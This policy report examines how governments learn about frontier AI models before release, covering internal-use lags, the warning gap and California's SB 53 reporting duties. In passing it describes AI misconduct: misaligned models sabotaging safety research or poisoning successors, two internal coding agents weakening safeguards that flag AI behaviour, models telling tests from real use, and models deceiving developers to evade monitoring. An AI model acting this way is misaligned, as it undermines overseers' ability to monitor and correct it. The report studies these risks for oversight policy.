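# Government visibility into frontier AI labs through reporting duties and pre-release access

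## What does it take for a government to see inside an AI company?

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models among the most capable of the day. Their staff usually work with each company's strongest model for some time before customers can. Government visibility into these companies means what public officials can learn about such models, and how soon. Laws in California and the European Union now require large developers to report certain risks and accidents, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also test some models by agreement with the companies. The hard case for all these arrangements is a capability jump, a large rise in what a company's best model can do over a period much shorter than the interval between reports. Officials may then be relying on a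 report that was accurate when written but is now badly out of date.

### The life of a model

Developers first pre-train a model on vast amounts of text, images and other data. This stage needs the most computation, taking weeks or months and occupying tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, reward good answers and penalise bad ones, and test it between rounds until it meets their specifications. They then connect it to tools and filters and deploy it, either internally or externally to customers or the public.

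Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it. Definitions differ on whether this includes models that outsiders can also use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts only systems available exclusively to the developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also counts models on public sale, since such a model may be helping to build its successor. The broader definition suits a government better because a company can run a public model internally with the safeguards removed and with access to private code. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that frontier labs often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research.

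Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanied the model, gives a dated account of one case. Early signs during training suggested very strong general abilities, and Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own systems. It therefore held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before opening it to wide internal use, which it had not done for any earlier model. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. In tests, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it to outside testers, including some government organisations, but decided against general release. On 7 April, six weeks after staff began using the model, Anthropic published the card and announced access for selected partners who maintain important software,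 for defensive work only.

Partner access and public release can also happen at the same time. Anthropic released a later model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may also keep a model to itself permanently.

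What an outsider can observe changes from stage to stage:

| Stage | What happens | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company runs a large data centre for weeks or months and saves snapshots of the model | The building and its power supply, but not what the model can do |
| First internal tests | Staff measure abilities and look for dangerous behaviour | Nothing, unless the company shares results |
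| Internal deployment | Staff use the model for research, coding and other real work | Nothing, unless the company or an employee tells someone |
| Access for selected outsiders | Government testers or partner companies try the model | Testers and partners see the model, on terms they have agreed with the company |
| Public release | Customers or the public use the model | Abilities and failures, without the company's help |

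The first outsiders to use a model are therefore usually people the company has let in. If they work for a government body and get the model before its developer offers it to customers or the public, this is called pre-release access.

### Why release is visible and internal use is not

Once a model is released, officials can learn a good deal about it even if no law requires the developer to report anything. Customers complain in public, researchers run their own tests, competitors compare the product with theirs, and journalists write about all of it. None of these people needs the developer's cooperation. An agency could probably get a fair idea of a new public model's strengths within days just by reading the news.

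When a company uses a model internally, the users are employees, and the records of what the model did sit on the company's servers. Kwon and Casper describe information as flowing only outward from the company, and only when the company chooses. Executives do volunteer some information. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's code. A remark like that is useful to a government, but officials cannot check it and do not know what the speaker left out.

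Released products also come in versions, which give a tester something fixed to test, while internal models can change from day to day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that its developer assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be considerably more capable, even though no single change was large enough to require disclosure under the company's own criteria.

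Legal powers to demand code or test results are hard to use when a company runs a model only internally, because the regulator has no sign that there is a model worth asking about. Governments step in earlier in other dangerous industries. US nuclear inspectors work on site with real-time monitoring data, and drug companies submit their trial protocols before testing begins.

AI rules draw on the habits of product regulation, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, considers a poor fit. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR argues that crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys come before sale because the main danger falls on the buyer. A powerful model can endanger people who never bought anything, because thieves may copy it while the company is merely storing it, employees may misuse it, and the model itself may pursue goals that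 nobody intended. METR concedes that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against theft. This is a fair argument against publishing everything at once, but a much weaker one against telling a government in confidence. Charnock and colleagues propose giving summaries to the public and sensitive detail to regulators over secure channels.

Public releases may also become a weaker guide to what companies have. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies may become reluctant to sell models that speed up AI research, because selling them could help competitors. How far internal models are ahead of released ones has to be measured, but in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney expect the lead to matter most in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology, where officials have the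 strongest reasons to want to know about it.

### Capability, use and incidents

A government may want to know what an internal model can do, how the company is using it, and what has gone wrong. Each of these requires different evidence.

Evidence of capability comes mostly from tests. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report scores on a few public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, and describe any step change in capability over their public models, for instance in offensive hacking. Developers would also report what share of the computing power they use to run models goes to internal models. A model can become more capable when it uses more computation while running, so a change in that share is a clue to capability even without a test score. Benchmarks become less useful over time because the best models eventually score near the top, where further progress no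 longer shows.

The same proposal calls for information on how the models are used, including which tasks they perform and whether they typically work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. It also covers the proportion of changes to model-training software that a human expert reviews. Incident reports cover events that have already happened, such as a security breach or a model acting against instructions. As Kwon and Casper stress, they leave out the ordinary operations that came before, so a regulator may learn of an accident without having seen any of what led to it.

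Suppose a company's new model can break into well-defended computer networks. The company tests for this ability and records the result. It then has the model work overnight, without review, on the software that will train its next model, and nothing goes wrong. An incident report would correctly be empty. A report on use would describe unsupervised software maintenance but not the model's hacking ability. A report on capability would give the hacking score but omit the unsupervised access. An official who saw only one of these reports could reasonably conclude that nothing was urgent. Even if the model deleted a database one night, the incident report alone might not show whether a very capable model had gone wrong or staff had given a mediocre one too much access.

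Charnock and colleagues add two more headings, safety mitigations and internal governance, which help an official judge how well a company is coping. Information about capability and use matters more for early warning because it can reveal a danger before it has done any harm.

### The warning gap

Delay is most harmful when an ability has military or cyber uses. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes an early-warning system in the US government for models that could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, or evade human control. Some of these abilities also help defenders. Software owners can use a model that finds flaws to fix their own systems, so a government with a head start can have critical systems repaired before others have a comparable tool. It can also prepare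 countermeasures and reassess its position relative to rival states.

US policy now reflects this reasoning. *Executive Order 14409*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before their planned release to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reads the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as an emerging means of attack. Because the 30 days are counted back from the planned release, they don't limit how long a model may already have had these abilities when the government gets access.

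A government that might want to stop a model, not just prepare for it, needs to know about it even earlier. Barnett (2026) observes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while the finished model can run on a few. Once the model exists, its owner may have no way to prove to others that it has deleted every copy.

The warning gap is the time between a capability existing inside a company and its becoming known to officials who could act on it. An unread document in an agency's inbox does not count as knowledge in any useful sense, and neither does a memo that never reaches anyone with authority. The gap is therefore the sum of four delays, and visibility is in time if

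*recognition + reporting + understanding + decision < time left before the event*

with both sides counted from the moment the capability first exists.

Recognition is the time the company itself takes to notice a new capability. It can be close to zero if training already shows signs of unusual strength. It can also be long, because new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go undetected.

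Reporting lasts from when the company notices something until an agency receives the information. This includes any wait for the next periodic report, and it can go on indefinitely if the company has no duty to report and nobody volunteers the information. Understanding depends on what the agency receives and who reads it. Even an expert may be unsure what to make of a summary without the underlying test data, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats technical capacity inside government as a requirement alongside access to the models. Finally, someone with authority decides what to do, if anything. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* identified a weakness at this stage in the American system of 2024, in which no agency was clearly responsible for certain risks specific to AI, such as model autonomy or deception.

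Because the delays add up, shortening only one may achieve little. A law requiring reports within an hour would not help much if the company took months to run the right test.

How early officials need information about a model depends on which event they want warning of and how long the response takes. The event might be the model's theft, its public release, an attack that uses it, or the start of internal deployment, which can follow the first tests very quickly. If repairing vulnerable software takes a month, officials need the information at least a month before the attack.

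Officials can get information about an AI company in four ways. The law can require the company to report specified information to an agency, at fixed intervals or after an incident. The company can agree to let government testers try a model. Intelligence agencies can gather information the company has not offered. Employees and contractors can tell officials what they have seen.

Under reporting duties and testing agreements, a government has to wait for the company to notice a capability or hand over the model. Intelligence officers and insiders may learn of the capability sooner, but they may have only partial information, which takes longer to interpret. An insider also has to recognize that the information matters to a regulator and accept the career risk of passing it on.

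## How long do companies hold stronger models than the public knows?

Companies rarely say publicly when staff began using a new model, so outsiders can measure the delay in only a few cases. One measure is the hidden interval, the time between a model's earliest dated use inside a company and the company's announcement. For 2026 models with usable dates, it ranged from about one to six weeks. The warning gap may be shorter, since a company can tell a government before it tells the public.

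### Cases from 2026

Claude Mythos Preview has the clearest record, with 42 days between its first internal use on 24 February and its announcement on 7 April. Anthropic's staff relied on it for real work during that time. Charnock and colleagues quote the company as saying that staff used the model widely during the later stages of its development. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that the model often had more access and less human supervision than earlier models. Some problems in the company's safety processes became apparent only through this internal use.

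Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports on its models. The last one before the announcement covered nothing stronger than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic describes as significantly less capable than Mythos Preview. Anyone who relied on that report in March would have underestimated what the company was running. The risk assessment Anthropic published with the card used results from outside testers, including government organisations, so at least one government body had access to the model before 7 April. Anthropic doesn't say how long before in its account of the testing.

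OpenAI took much less time to disclose the unnamed model behind its recent mathematical results. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that an internal system had settled a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026) in a post of the same title, the company set the model to work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two famous problems and noticing a "step change in performance" in the model. The proof was ready on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

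In the middle of that week, OpenAI launched a different model, which its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, two days after the internal model began its run. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reported that OpenAI then described the internal model as more capable than GPT-6 Astra. An official who tested Astra on launch day would have been testing the best model on sale, but OpenAI was already using a better one.

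On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same internal model, which it had still not released. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. A week before publication, an independent advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to stop testing private models on hard mathematics problems, because laboratories might get ahead of the rest of the field. OpenAI replied in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that testing internal models on mathematics and science remains important, and that it was working to release this one. The mathematicians' concern is fairness to researchers, but halting such tests would also deprive governments of published proofs, one of the few outward signs of an internal model's strength.

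OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra for at least 45 days before releasing it to customers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, describes training experiments on Astra-class models from 20 July. On 7 August, the company found preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities under its own risk framework, and it restricted the model to more secure research environments. It launched Astra 27 days later. The system card includes test results from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, so UK AISI also had access before the launch.

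The dates for two other models are less complete. An internal Claude model found the core of a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, on 16 October. Anthropic published the result that month, but staff may have been using the model for some time before the discovery. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

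| Model | Earliest dated internal use | When a government had access | Public announcement | Release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | Before 7 April | 7 April | Selected partners from 7 April, no general release | 42 days to announcement |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 July, in training experiments | Before 3 September | 3 September at the latest | From 3 September | 45 days to release |
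| OpenAI's mathematics model | 1 September | Not known | 8 September | Still unreleased on 6 October | 7 days to announcement, more than 35 to release |
| Claude model behind the 3-SAT result | 16 October | Not known | By 31 October | Not known | At most 15 days from discovery to announcement |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September | Not known | 28 September, in the press | Shelved | Not known |

This record is weakest on when governments got access to models. A test result in a system card proves only that testers had some version of the model before publication. They might have had it for three days or a month, and the difference matters a lot to anyone trying to prepare a response.

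The known intervals between internal use and announcement are all well under three months. A company that reported to a government once a quarter could start using a model internally and announce it between two reports.

### Why delay costs more when models do AI research

Unlike an ordinary product, a model that does AI research can help build its successor while it is still secret. If a company keeps such a model secret for six weeks, it may already be testing the successor by the time officials learn of the first model.

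The effect depends on how much the model speeds up research. If research runs at *s* times its normal speed for *d* days, the company makes as much progress as it would in *s × d* days at normal speed. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold where AI compresses two years of progress into one, or *s* = 2. At that speed, a hidden interval of 42 days would yield 84 days of ordinary progress.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not reach this threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The model's gains were above the company's previous trend, but Anthropic attributed them to causes other than AI-accelerated research. A government would have reason to ask what evidence the company used, because whether AI is accelerating research affects how soon the next model might arrive.

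Faster individual work does not speed up overall progress by the same amount. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of an average fourfold productivity gain among staff using Mythos Preview. If that gain applied to half of the research process and the other half, such as waiting for computing power, took as long as before, the whole process would run only 1.6 times as fast. In that case, 42 days would yield about 67 days of progress. OpenAI makes the same point about its own measurements in its September post, where it says that the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and that computing power remains a limit.

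Hidden use of models for research could also affect the quality of later models. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research, put exploitable flaws into code or poison its successor's training data. Stix and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a company assigns AI research to a model that covertly pursues its own goals, and the model gains access and resources through that work. Testing the eventual product might not reveal where the problem started. In a milder but real case, OpenAI disclosed on 20 October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

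The public tends to learn about a model's research ability when the model is released. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model "High" for AI self-improvement. The rating appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, the day the model launched. The card has a section on internal deployment, as the GPT-6 Astra card does. Such sections improve the record, but they are published too late to serve as a warning about the weeks before release.

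### What OpenAI's research figures measure

OpenAI has published more than its competitors about its internal use of AI for research. In its September post, it reported building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

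It followed this on 18 November with a second *Research acceleration* report (2026). The main results, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), concern tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

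These are estimated success rates on work that OpenAI's researchers chose to give to agents. The tasks were not the same in both months, and OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegated. The comparison could overstate the agents' improvement if researchers learned to pick suitable tasks, or understate it if they began delegating harder ones. A doubling in seven months is still hard to dismiss, especially since success rose in both time bands, but OpenAI does not present it as a pure measure of capability.

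For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded, and it excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. If agents failed more often in those sessions, the published success rates were too high. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so readers cannot treat the two reports as a single trend.

Success rates also varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band.

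The median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. OpenAI notes that the increase partly reflects a shift to more expensive models and changes in how the agents run. The figure shows how heavily researchers rely on agents, but it is weak evidence of how much faster they make discoveries.

None of these numbers shows how far an internal model is ahead of a public one, and an outsider cannot run a public model on OpenAI's private tasks to compare the scores. Extrapolating from public tests is also risky. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that benchmark-based estimates of the length of task AI can complete with 80% success were 33 times as long as the length measured for matching models on OpenAI's real work. Naam concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on misleading charts. Real research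 is messier than most tests, but some researchers' requests may have been impossible to fulfil, which would make the agents look weaker than they are.

In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues base their estimates on public models and report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. An agency that used such estimates to guess at the capabilities of unreleased models would be extrapolating from an uncertain starting point.

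OpenAI's disclosures are useful to a government because they describe work in progress as well as finished products. OpenAI published the October figures within about seven weeks of the start of that month. But the disclosures are voluntary, and the company gave no date for another update. Naam complains that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed.

### How missing models affect the estimate

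The cases above include only models that have been disclosed. This makes the typical hidden interval look shorter than it is, because models with long intervals are more likely to still be hidden and therefore missing from the cases.

Suppose a company starts using two new models every month. It announces one of each pair after one month and the other after five, so the true average delay is three months. Six months after the first pair, an observer would know of six models with one-month delays but only two with five-month delays, and would calculate an average of two months, a third too low. Waiting longer would reduce the error but would not correct for models the company never disclosed.

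The starting dates also lower the estimate. Anthropic saw signs of Mythos Preview's strength during training, before staff began using it. OpenAI had already noticed a jump in its mathematics model by 1 September. Counting from when each capability first existed would give a longer hidden interval than the one in the table, but we don't know how much longer.

Some selection works in the opposite direction, because these models attracted attention for being unusually capable or surprising in some way. A company may release a minor update within days of first using it internally, and nobody would write about it. Six weeks may therefore overestimate the gap for an average model, but a government worried about capability jumps has less reason to care about average models.

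Commercial incentives also tend to shorten the interval. An early announcement can attract customers and investors, and a company that waits may lose the credit to a rival. OpenAI announced its fluid-motion proof three days after the agents found it, knowing that a mathematician at New York University and an Anthropic employee had been working on related problems. The two had made their breakthrough on 15 August, and rumours had reached OpenAI by 1 September. Willison estimates that the whole OpenAI effort would have cost about $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. A company that spends that much to be first is unlikely to keep the result secret.

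Companies may also publish for political reasons. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the September research figures appeared the same weekend as a post by OpenAI's chief scientist calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Evidence of rapid progress supported that argument.

These incentives make a very long delay less likely for an ability that impresses the public, but they are weaker for a dangerous ability. OpenAI announced the mathematical proof within three days. It found its first evidence of Astra's critical cyber capabilities on 7 August and made that date public on 6 September, after the model was on sale. This difference is consistent with the weaker incentives, but OpenAI had good reason to secure the model before discussing it, and two disclosures by one company prove little.

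The incentive to release a model may reverse if the model speeds up AI research, since selling it could help competitors, as Delaney and colleagues warn. Six weeks is a reasonable working estimate of how long a developer holds a strong model before publicising it, but the public cases provide no upper limit for models that a developer prefers to keep to itself.

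## What must companies report under California's SB 53 and similar state laws?

California requires developers to report some information even about models they do not release. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). Frontier developers must report certain accidents within days, and the largest must also send the state regular summaries of the risks they find in using their own models. An increase in a model's capability does not by itself trigger any duty under the act. Officials may learn of one from a summary, but when and how much they are told depends mostly on the company.

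### Which companies the act covers

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53* (2025), the act's text in the AGORA archive of AI laws, includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in this count, as well as the original training run. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to take past that threshold, so the law can apply long before there is a product.

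Most of the act's duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A new company with a powerful model but little revenue would still have to report accidents and publish basic facts about any model it released. But it would not have to publish a safety framework or tell the state about internal use of its models, and it would not be subject to the act's fines.

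The threshold is based on computation, which is only a rough guide to capability. If a company found a way to train with much less computation, it could build a highly capable model below the threshold and not have to report anything to California about it. The California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them. Kwon and Casper add that California has no register of developers, so the state has to work out for itself which companies are covered.

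### Duties on release and duties on internal use

Nearly every duty in SB 53 depends on the idea of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
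- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The risk can come from developing, storing, using or deploying a model, so a model that never leaves the company can pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

Large developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how they assess and manage these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, such as the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model might get around the company's oversight. Each company chooses its own thresholds. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

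When a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. For smaller developers, this can be a short list of facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

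To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Under this definition, Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos Preview when it gave selected partners access on 7 April, even though it never released the model to the public. The earlier access for outside testers and the six weeks of staff use did not count as deployment, so Anthropic did not have to publish a transparency report until 7 April.

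| Duty | Who must comply | What triggers it | Who receives the information | Does it cover a model used only internally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | Standing duty, with yearly review | The public | Yes, in general terms |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Deployment to a third party | The public | No |
| Internal-use summary | Large developers | The calendar | Cal OES, in confidence | Yes |
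| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Discovery of an incident | Cal OES, within 15 days | Yes |
| Urgent notice | All frontier developers | Discovery that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, within 24 hours | Yes |

The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, has a web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, that directs developers to a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. Members of the public can also report incidents there.

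### What counts as a critical safety incident

The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
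- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception by a model is the only kind of critical safety incident that companies must report before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the country's most capable model and nobody was injured, the company would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident, even though most governments would want to know about it within hours.

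The deception category is the closest the act comes to an early warning, and it could well apply to a model used only internally. Reporting still depends on the company's staff noticing the behaviour, concluding that the model was deceiving them rather than making a mistake, and deciding that the episode shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. A company could reasonably treat a minor case as a software fault.

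The 15 days start when the company discovers the incident. If staff take a month to find out that a model has been disabling its monitoring software, Cal OES may not hear about it until about six weeks after the behaviour began. The 24-hour notice may not reach Cal OES, because the company can send it to the police or another public safety agency instead.

An incident report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short and plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. It doesn't have to include test results or describe what else the model can do.

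### Would a capability jump appear in the internal-use summary?

In its opening findings, the Legislature describes incident reporting as a way for government to respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But a new capability is not itself an incident, so any warning of a capability jump before harm or deception occurs has to come from the internal-use summary.

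SB 53 requires a large developer to send Cal OES summaries of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its frontier models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and gives the agency in writing. The act sets no maximum interval and doesn't require Cal OES to approve the schedule.

Suppose a company's internal model suddenly becomes much better at breaking into computer networks. For Cal OES to learn of this from a summary, the company must first assess what the new ability means for catastrophic risk from internal use, because without an assessment it has nothing to summarise. It must then mention the ability in the summary, which isn't due until the next reporting date.

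Under the act, large developers must follow their own frameworks. If a framework promises a new assessment whenever a model passes a certain hacking score, the company is legally required to carry out that assessment once a model passes. This makes the summary more useful than the clause alone suggests. However, the company chooses the score and can wait until the next scheduled summary to tell the state. It can also change the score and publish the change up to 30 days later.

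A quarterly summary could easily arrive after the model it covers has been announced. If a model enters internal use on a random day, the next reporting date is about 45 days away on average, and sometimes three months. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 42 days before its announcement. If Anthropic's summaries were due on the first day of each calendar quarter, Cal OES could have received one covering the model on 1 April, six days before the announcement. If they were due a month later, on 1 May, the summary would have arrived more than three weeks after the announcement.

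The act's wording gives companies further discretion. A framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that the act does not define "extensively". It could refer to how many staff use the model, how long they use it or how important the work is. A company might give a model to 50 researchers for a month and consider this too limited to need a review. The clause on summaries does not include the word, though, so a company that has assessed the risk of light internal use must still summarise the assessment.

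The act doesn't define "internal use" either. On a plain reading, the phrase covers a company's own use of any of its frontier models, including those already on sale. This matches the broader definition of internal deployment that Charnock and colleagues use. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a model that staff are only testing, or one that is running experiments as part of its own training.

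Companies also decide when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, so the gradual daily changes that Kwon and Casper imagine might never count as substantial. The next summary should still cover the resulting model if the company has assessed it.

Officials may learn little even from a timely summary. The state receives the company's account of its assessment without the underlying test data, methods or incident logs, and Kwon and Casper find no independent way for officials to check that account. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company that underestimated its model because of a poor test would probably qualify for that exemption.

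*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 more favourably. It presents the law as a system in which companies are trusted to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The report also concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Verification is much less developed than trust at present, since the act creates no power to inspect a model or demand test results.

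### Who can see the reports

Incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from employees are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES must also restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. These rules protect trade secrets and might encourage companies to be frank, but they also prevent outside experts from pointing out what a summary omits.

The act's incident section, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, lets Cal OES or the state's Attorney General share incident reports and employee reports with the federal government, the Governor, the Legislature or other state agencies. They must first strongly consider trade secrets and national security. The clause does not mention internal-use summaries. Kwon and Casper describe the sharing power as covering reports in general, but a narrower reading that excludes these summaries fits the text better,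 especially given the need-to-know rule. Still, the act does not explicitly ban sharing summaries, and a federal official might qualify as someone who needs to know. Until this is settled, Cal OES has the least authority to share the summaries, which are the documents most likely to mention a capability jump.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report will not cover the internal-use summaries, so a reader might learn how many incidents companies reported in a year but not how capable their internal models had become.

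Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A large developer may be liable if it fails to send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that could count as large, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The leading companies have far more revenue, so a public lawsuit might deter them more than the fine would.

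Federal rules and contracts could also replace or override parts of the act. Cal OES may designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter incident reporting, and a developer can then comply with that instead, even if it requires no report to California. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois included similar provisions. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, which might matter for models used in secret government work.

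### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had decided to treat as "High" risk for cybersecurity. A few days later the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law. OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

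The dispute was about internal use. OpenAI's safety rules at the time, the *Preparedness Framework*, appeared to require safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself whenever the company internally deployed a model rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest the safeguards were always required for such models. It says the company meant to require them only for models that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods.

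OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53, and that neither its tests nor its internal experts had found long-range autonomy in the model. But according to the system card, OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The company monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that such monitoring would not adequately guard against the risks of internal deployment. If the rule applied, OpenAI had apparently not met it.

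Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model had already led public rankings for autonomous work. OpenAI's reading is possible, but OpenAI published it on the same day as the model's system card. A law that enforces a company's own rules is much weaker if the company can explain what a rule meant after someone alleges a breach. The act's good-faith exception covers only statements, not the separate duty to follow the framework, so a court would still have to decide what OpenAI had promised.

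No court is publicly known to have been asked to rule on the complaint. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation when Nolan asked, and no enforcement action has since become public. The complaint was possible only because OpenAI had released the model and published a system card with it. If OpenAI had kept GPT-5.3-Codex for its own staff, it would still have had to follow the framework, but outsiders would have had no document in which to spot the problem.

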